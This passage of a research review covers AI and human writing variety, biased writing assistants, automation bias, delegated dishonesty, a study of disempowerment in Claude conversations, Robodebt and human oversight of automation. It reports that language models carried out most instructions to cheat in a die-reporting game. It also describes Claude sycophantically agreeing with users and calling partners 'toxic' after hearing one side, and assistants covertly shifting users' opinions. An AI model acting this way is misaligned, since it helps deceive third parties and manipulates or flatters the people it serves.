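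Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by taking an AI idea, but readers end up with a narrower range of stories.

Most later experiments had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results and found that people's ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied when they used AI. That is a large effect, though with so few results the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3. Text that AI writes alone seems to vary even less. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays.

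### Whether different models give the same answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that using many different models would keep writing varied. The researchers sent 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

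Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lacked a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores of about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests, but any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggested.

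Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and about 80% of them compared time to a river. But people have made the same comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows how often people today would make it if given the same request. The researchers tried to find out with a small pilot study, but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers.

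Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When the models were told to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

### Indian and American writers

AI suggestions can also make one group write more like another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style more than Americans moved towards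 the Indians' style.

The suggestions explain part of this. The system's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals. Most Indian writers ignored these and wrote about what they had in mind, but the details still changed. In an essay on Diwali written without AI, one participant described earthen lamps and the worship of cows and the goddess Laxmi. Essays written with AI focused more on family gatherings, gifts and warmth, which could describe almost any festival.

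Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the AI had simply corrected the Indian writers' grammar, and found no significant fall in their grammatical errors. They also trained a program to guess a writer's country. On the emails, which mentioned no food or festivals, it was right 83% of the time when people wrote without AI and 60% when they wrote with it. Some readers might welcome this, since an employer who can't tell where a writer is from can't discriminate on that basis. But the writers hadn't asked for this change, and the study can't show whether they would have.

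### Leaving choices to the model

Kreminski, in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, explains homogenisation by how few choices the user makes. A text of 1,500 words contains at least roughly 1,500 choices. Someone who types a one-sentence request makes only a few of them and leaves the rest to a model that tends to choose what is most probable. If a thousand tenants type "complain about my broken boiler", their letters will probably open in the same way, make the same points in the same order and take the same tone, whereas letters they wrote themselves would have differed in all three. The way companies train models may add to this, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that training on people's ratings of answers can reduce variety.

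If this explanation is right, stories should vary more when people keep more of the choices. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested this with 285 students, who wrote a 1,000-word story alone and another with ChatGPT. The stories they wrote alone had an average similarity of 0.65. The average was 0.71 when students planned the second story and let ChatGPT write it, 0.74 when they worked with ChatGPT throughout, and 0.78 when they could only accept or reject its output. Raters also liked the stories from this last group less than those from students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, though, and a newer model might have written better stories.

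Even one person in an automated writing process can restore some variety by stepping in at the right stage. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested stories in which a different person or AI carried out each step of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Raters found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were less varied. Having a person plan or revise the story raised variety much more than having a person draft or review it. Human revision, unlike human planning, also made the stories less creative.

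People who use AI only to polish their work may lose little. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a study not yet peer reviewed, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors and explain them. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people thought of their own and AI helped only with the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more alike in wording.

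Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when both worked alone, but the difference was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. Dong and Yakura also asked AI models to imitate each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. The best model produced only 75% as much variety as the people who had worked without AI. But individual writers still had a reason to use AI's ideas, because independent raters gave them higher scores for creativity.

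### Studies that found no loss

Some experiments found that AI increased variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people read example ideas before they proposed their own. Those who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than those who saw only other people's. A random pair of ideas from the AI group would differ more than a random pair from the other group about 65% of the time. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks that repeatedly reworked stories. The all-AI network began with the most variety and then lost some, while the network that mixed people and AI ended with the most.

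A formula from Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, helps to reconcile these results with the others. Let *x* be the share of people who use AI, and pick two texts at random. Their average difference is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*_H + *x*²*D*_A + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*_HA,

where *D*_H is the average difference between two texts that people wrote alone, *D*_A the difference between two texts written with AI, and *D*_HA the difference between one of each. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.65. If a quarter of people use AI, variety is still 0.60, because the AI texts are alike but differ from everyone else's. It falls to 0.55 when half of people use AI and to 0.30 when everyone does. A culture could therefore see little change for years and then lose variety quickly as the last people adopt the same tool.

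Nguyen and colleagues collected texts written under various arrangements and mixed them in different proportions, but did not observe people adopting AI. When AI suggested ideas and people wrote the final text, full adoption produced slightly less varied stories than human work did, but more varied scientific hypotheses. This seems to contradict Dong and Yakura, who found that AI ideas made metaphors more alike. The results may differ because a metaphor is so short that whoever supplies the idea supplies most of the text.

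Companies could also preserve variety by making their assistants less uniform. In the same study, using five models and many invented characters usually produced more variety than using one model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by Doshi and Hauser with plots from ten AI characters and reached a similar conclusion. These findings suggest that homogenisation comes more from giving everyone the same assistant with the same settings, as is usual now, than from a fixed property of AI.

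### Whether writing assistants change opinions

A writing assistant could nudge people towards a political position. For "Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views" (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. People with an assistant argued its side more often, and their own opinions also leaned that way in a survey afterwards. Rushing doesn't fully explain the result, because people who spent several minutes on the post were influenced too. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased.

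Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later repeated the test with 2,582 people on other topics, including standardised testing and the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully explain the effect, so people may partly come to believe what they have just written.

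The two studies share several researchers, so an independent replication could strengthen the result. The researchers also measured opinions right after the writing, so the shifts may fade, as AI's effect mostly did in the debate experiments. If the shifts instead add up in people who use the same assistant every working day, a slight bias in a popular assistant could move millions of people's opinions in the same direction, and few of them would think of it as persuasion.

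### Whether readers mind

Readers often like AI writing when they don't know what it is. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the present day, along with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Participants told them apart 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, and the researchers suspect they preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand. If so, comparing AI with poets such as Chaucer and T. S. Eliot may favour AI.

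Expert readers are harder to please, but they too sometimes prefer AI writing. In "Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers" (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had AI models and students from leading creative writing programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Expert readers, who did not know which passages were AI-written, strongly preferred the human ones when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81, the experts preferred the AI passages. The study didn't test whether AI could keep a reader's interest for 300 pages.

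In 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans found that telling readers AI had written a text lowered their ratings by about 6%. But what readers say may differ from what they do. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave people the beginning of a story by GPT-4 and told half of them that a human had written it. The other half, who knew AI had written it, rated the story lower but gave up just as much of their pay to read the ending.

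### Books and screenplays

Publishers have more to lose than readers from misjudging whether AI wrote a book. In March 2026 Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that was first self-published, after allegations that AI had written much of it. The author denied using AI herself and said that someone she had hired to edit the book had used it. A year earlier, readers had found exchanges with chatbots left in the text of several self-published romance novels. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, now lets its members label books as "Human Authored", but it relies largely on their word.

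In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement compensates authors for piracy, not for competition from AI-written books. In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 published novelists the same year, 39% said that AI had already reduced their income. They may be right, but writers can't easily tell why a book sold badly or why they didn't get a commission.

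Screenwriters won stronger protection because they could strike together. Under the contract that ended their 2023 strike and ran until May 2026, American studios could not credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. Writers could still choose to use AI if the studio agreed. The Academy that awards the Oscars was less strict. It announced in April 2025 that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, though voters should consider how central people were to the creative work. The writers' contract gave individual writers control over their own work, but it didn't stop them all from choosing the same AI assistant.

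### When models learn from AI text

AI companies train new models partly on text from the web, which now includes a lot of AI writing. This could cause model collapse, in which successive models learn from earlier models' output and gradually lose whatever was rare in the original data.

Suppose a model learns from 100 tenants' letters, one of which contains "nithered", a northern English word for very cold. It writes 100 new letters, each with a 1% chance of containing the word, and a second model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new letters contains it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case the second model can't learn the word or pass it on. If the word survives, it could be lost in the same way in the next round. Given enough rounds, it will disappear 99% of the time, and in the other 1% it will end up in every letter.

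Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) saw something similar when they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then, over several generations, on its own output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation, quality fell only slightly.

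Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed why keeping human text makes such a difference. In a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new AI data replaces the old data. If it is added to the old data instead, each generation's output is a smaller share of the total. The error can then never exceed the original error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

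The web resembles this second case more than the first, since old pages stay available and people keep writing new ones. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely as long as companies keep human text in their training data. But an archive from before 2022 can't contain a word that teenagers invent in 2027. If most of the text that uses the word comes from AI, models may learn it late or not at all. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) adds that people are part of the loop, because they adapt their language to the model they use.

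### AI words in speech

People seem to be picking up AI's vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues examined about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes, and found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common soon after its release. Some speakers may have read their talks from AI-edited scripts, so Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) looked only at unscripted conversation, in 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. Many words typical of AI had become more common there too, while words with similar meanings showed no such trend.

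Neither study shows whether the speakers used chatbots or picked up the words from colleagues, and some of the words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Saying "delve" more often also does little harm. The finding matters mainly because it suggests that AI can influence people's language even if they write everything themselves.

### Print, broadcasting and cheap publishing

Earlier technologies standardised language too. William Caxton, England's first printer, complained in 1490 that some English people said "egges" and others "eyren", and that he did not know which to print. Printers gradually settled on common forms, so readers across the country could understand the same books. The linguist Tullio De Mauro credited television with spreading standard Italian among people who had grown up speaking dialects. These changes had drawbacks, but few Italians would give up a common language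 to reverse them.

Some of the change that people blame on AI began before it. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to guess scientists' first languages from their papers in English. The programs' scores have fallen by 10 to 12 percentage points over the years, but most of the drop came before chatbots, around 2016, when machine translation improved. The drop after ChatGPT was small and could be due to chance. However, when the researchers had a language model rewrite papers, it removed more traces of the first language than had disappeared over the years.

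The comparison with print works best for spelling and style. Printers made spelling more uniform while giving people far more stories and arguments to choose from. The evidence so far suggests that AI also affects style more than content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts which found that AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. If people mainly use AI to polish their own ideas, it may affect writing much as print did. The comparison fails for people who also ask AI what to write, because printing presses didn't suggest plots or arguments.

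Cheap AI tools can also add variety by bringing in new writers. A nurse with a good story and no time, or a scientist who thinks in Mandarin, may now publish something that would otherwise not exist. Experiments in which everyone writes a story, with or without AI, can't measure this effect because the number of writers is fixed. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after language models became widely available. The average new book was worse, but some of those just below the bestsellers were better than before. Readers gain only if they can find those better books, and AI systems increasingly choose what readers see.

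## Whether people keep their own judgement when AI advises or decides

People also ask AI systems what to do, and some institutions let AI make the decisions. The usual safeguard is to give a person the final say, but a simple calculation shows that this can achieve very little.

Suppose an adviser at a tenants' charity uses AI to work out which of 100 tenants can claim compensation from their landlords, then reviews every case herself. The AI gets 80 cases right and 20 wrong. The adviser accepts 76 (95%) of the right answers and wrongly rejects the other four. She corrects four (20%) of the wrong answers and misses the other 16. Together they get 80 cases right, the same number as the AI would have got alone, because the four errors she corrects are offset by the four she introduces.

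If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *a* the share of its right answers that she accepts and *c* the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, the pair is right in *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* of cases. The pair beats the AI only if

*c* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*).

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4, so the share of wrong answers the adviser corrects must be more than four times the share of right answers she rejects. She can achieve this by catching more mistakes or by rejecting good advice less often.

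| AI is right | She accepts right answers | She corrects wrong answers | The pair is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 91% |

In the last row the AI has improved and the adviser hasn't changed. She now makes the results worse, and would have to catch 95% of the AI's mistakes to avoid doing so. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If the four tenants she helps are facing eviction and the four she harms each lose £50, her review is well worth having.

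### How people and AI do together

In most experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured each gap in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

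Two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show how much the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In the same set-up with pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well can also tell when to distrust the AI, while people who know little can't. Across all the experiments, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was the better partner, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

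The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, but this gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so most of this evidence is about people checking a complete answer. Creating something leaves more room to share the work, since a person can supply the idea and the AI can do the routine parts.

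Newer models have not changed the overall pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI alone beat people on decisions but was about equal to them on creative tasks. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

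AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the latest models. Comparison with "the better partner" is a demanding standard, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better on a given task.

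### When the advice is wrong

Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Nobody read the scans without suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

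Shaw and Nave (2026) did make this comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

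People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without AI.

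Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where the person keeps thinking about the result. However, they counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, even though people often give those same wrong answers unaided. Some participants may have thought about the puzzle and made the same mistake themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore better evidence of harm than the 79.8% figure.

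In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback, and still accepted 92.2% of the right ones. Across all the experiments, people corrected 19.7% of the wrong answers they received. By the formula, if they consulted an AI that was right 80% of the time and accepted 92.7% of its right answers, they would score about 78%, slightly worse than the AI. With pay and feedback, they corrected 37.1% of the wrong answers, which would raise their score to about 81%, slightly better than the AI.

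But few jobs offer feedback this fast, and a loan officer gets none on the applicants she refuses. If an AI were right 95% of the time, feedback might also teach people to stop checking it.

Good judgement includes knowing when not to answer, and AI seems to weaken this too. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

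In a later experiment, participants without AI got 28% of the questions right and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. Those with AI got 10% right and rated their confidence at 76. It helped only a little to pay people 10 cents for a right answer, take away 10 cents for a wrong one, and remind them of this before every question. Under those terms, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. The effect was as large when the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

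The participants had no way of knowing that the advice was bad, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they conclude from its quality that following it can't have been sensible delegation. Someone whose chatbot usually answers factual questions correctly has some reason to believe it about a film, and the three more advanced models that the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right. The experiments do show that people fail to adjust their trust to the kind of question, and a system trained mostly on text is likely to guess about an obscure visual detail.

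### Delegating dishonesty

Delegation can also weaken moral judgement. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a game in which 597 people privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Anyone could cheat by reporting a six every time. Among people who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest.

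The others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each roll. This fell to about 50% when they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, and to about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit". In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

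The dial let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. The tenant with the broken boiler might never falsely claim that her carpet was ruined. But if she tells her agent to get as much compensation as possible, it might make that claim for her, and she might not ask how it got the money.

Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether people would use the same dial to instruct a human assistant. Managers have long told their staff to hit a target without asking how, so the problem may be vague instructions in general. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they were no more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask other people. In a second game, where participants reported earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they were slightly more likely to ask machines.

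People and machines differed much more in how often they complied with these requests. Human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. A general reminder about honesty reduced the models' compliance somewhat. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each user's instructions worked best, but a company could hardly write such a ban for every kind of cheating.

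These were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The sums were also tiny. But employees who refuse to cheat are a safeguard that organisations get without asking for it, and a company that replaces its claims staff with software loses that safeguard unless someone builds a substitute. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time.

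### What people ask Claude to decide

Experiments show how people use an AI's answers to puzzles, such as ones about dice, but most people don't ask chatbots about such things. *Who's in Charge?* looks at 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The other two are at the University of Toronto, one of them also at the ACS Research Group, and both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Some of the team therefore had reason to hope that few conversations would show people giving up their own judgement, while others had reason to expect many.

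The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might distort her value judgements by pressing her into ranking jobs above nature, which she wouldn't do on her own. Or she might be short of time and send a public comment, drafted by the AI, that misstates her position.

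By this definition, losing a skill or taking advice is not disempowering in itself, so the measure is narrower than deskilling and closer to what Krook and Vallor fear.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

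The rates were much higher in personal matters. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. In some cases, users asked dozens of times for romantic messages, which came with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and sent them almost unchanged. In others, Claude declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. When Claude distorted beliefs, it did so mostly by agreeing emphatically with what users already thought, and rarely by inventing facts.

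Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had done something that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice.

Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell well below average when users had acted against their values and showed it, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training models only to please users could therefore make the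 problem worse. When the researchers tested one of Anthropic's training signals on invented conversations, it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

In the same sample, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unknown. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the rise was gradual. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Users may also have complained less about errors as models made fewer obvious ones, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations.

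The study didn't compare Claude with other sources of advice, such as friends, who also take sides after hearing half a story, or horoscopes, which are based on less evidence than Claude has. It also didn't count conversations that left people better informed or surer of what they wanted. It therefore can't show whether Claude makes people's judgement worse overall. It does show that the risk is concentrated in the decisions that Krook and Vallor most want people to make themselves.

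### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

People can ignore a chatbot's advice, but they have much less choice when an institution delegates a decision about them, as hundreds of thousands of Australians found under a government scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2016, software took the yearly income in benefit recipients' tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, people had to explain why, sometimes with payslips from years before, or the government demanded money back.

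Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost her job, and lived on benefits from January to June. She truthfully reported no income for those months. The software spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year. After automating the process, the government sent as many as 20,000 letters a week.

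Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish these rulings, and the government didn't challenge them in a higher court or change the scheme. Each successful appeal corrected only that person's debt, and the software kept producing others. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when a test case was before the Federal Court. The following year it agreed to repay A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

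In the Netherlands, officials did review the cases, but their review hardly helped. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013 it used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and not being a Dutch citizen could raise the score. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores, but they couldn't see why the model had picked a family, so they began with a suspicion they had no way to test.

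Appeals failed for a different reason than in Australia. Officials read the law as requiring a family to repay everything if it had made even a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or part of its own contribution. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Much of the harm came from the strict rule and from fraud investigations that officials had started without the model, so better software would not have prevented that harm.

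Both systems were far simpler than today's AI. Robodebt relied on a division that anyone could check on paper, and the Dutch model only ranked applications. A modern language model might have picked up that a woman had worked for half the year, but it would also be harder for her to find out why it had decided against her. The most worrying part of Robodebt is that its error was so simple and the scheme still took more than three years to stop. The people in charge kept using it despite plenty of evidence that it was wrong.

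### Courts and governments today

Governments now use language models to help prepare decisions, but usually require an official to make the final decision. In 2025 the UK Home Office published its evaluation of a tool that summarises interviews with asylum seekers. The tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of its summaries contained errors or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial. If a summary leaves out the threat that made someone flee, an official who reads only the summary can't know about the omission. She may think carefully about the case and still get it wrong, because she is considering only the facts that the AI included.

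Judges have started to use AI too. In 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed that he had used it to summarise the documents in a case. He wrote that he had checked the summaries and that the decision was his own. The same year, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

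These judges could still explain what had gone wrong and correct it. A junior official with a thousand AI-prepared cases to approve is in a weaker position. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people in this position, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone is built to take the force of a crash, and the person nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame when it fails, even if she had little power to prevent it.

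### When people should follow the machine

In some decisions, people's own judgement is a larger problem than deferring to AI. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied New York judges who decided whether to jail defendants before trial, mainly to make sure they returned to court. The researchers trained a program on past cases to predict who would fail to appear. In their simulation, following the program would have cut missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more missed dates. It could do this while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

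The researchers couldn't see what jailed defendants would have done if released. They partly solved this by using differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. The simulation also assumes that judges care only about missed court dates, but some may have had other good reasons for their decisions.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar problem in hiring. They studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New workers stayed about 15% longer after the test was introduced. Managers could hire someone with a lower score if they thought they knew better, but managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. The exceptions seem to have reflected bias or mistakes more often than useful knowledge, if staying in the job is a fair measure of a good hire.

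AI can also help by deciding where people should look most carefully. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists found 29% more cancers than with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan, and did 44% fewer readings. They still used their own judgement to decide which women to call back.

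Software can be biased too, as it was against the Dutch parents. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that software used by American hospitals to choose patients for extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. It predicted how much patients would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. But the researchers could find this bias by running the software on thousands of records, and predicting illness instead of cost removed most of it. Nobody can test a loan officer on thousands of identical applicants or quickly change which traits she responds to. This is a strong argument for using software in decisions where prejudice is common, provided that outsiders can examine it and the institution has to act on what they find, neither of which was true of Robodebt.

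## Whether people can still supervise AI systems and take back control

Robodebt kept producing false debts for years because the people in charge did not act on what they knew. Other systems fail because nobody notices the problem, or because no remaining staff can do the work. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and people can lose control if any part breaks. They add that people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. For example, a bank loses some control over its lending if its staff stop noticing when its software wrongly refuses loans.

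### The irony of automation

Better machines can leave people less able to supervise them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why, using the example of industrial plants where computers handled routine control and operators stood by for emergencies. Engineers had automated whatever they could, which left operators with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

An experienced operator can change an industrial plant's output smoothly, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has only watched a screen for years may have become a beginner again. That operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

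Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do that.

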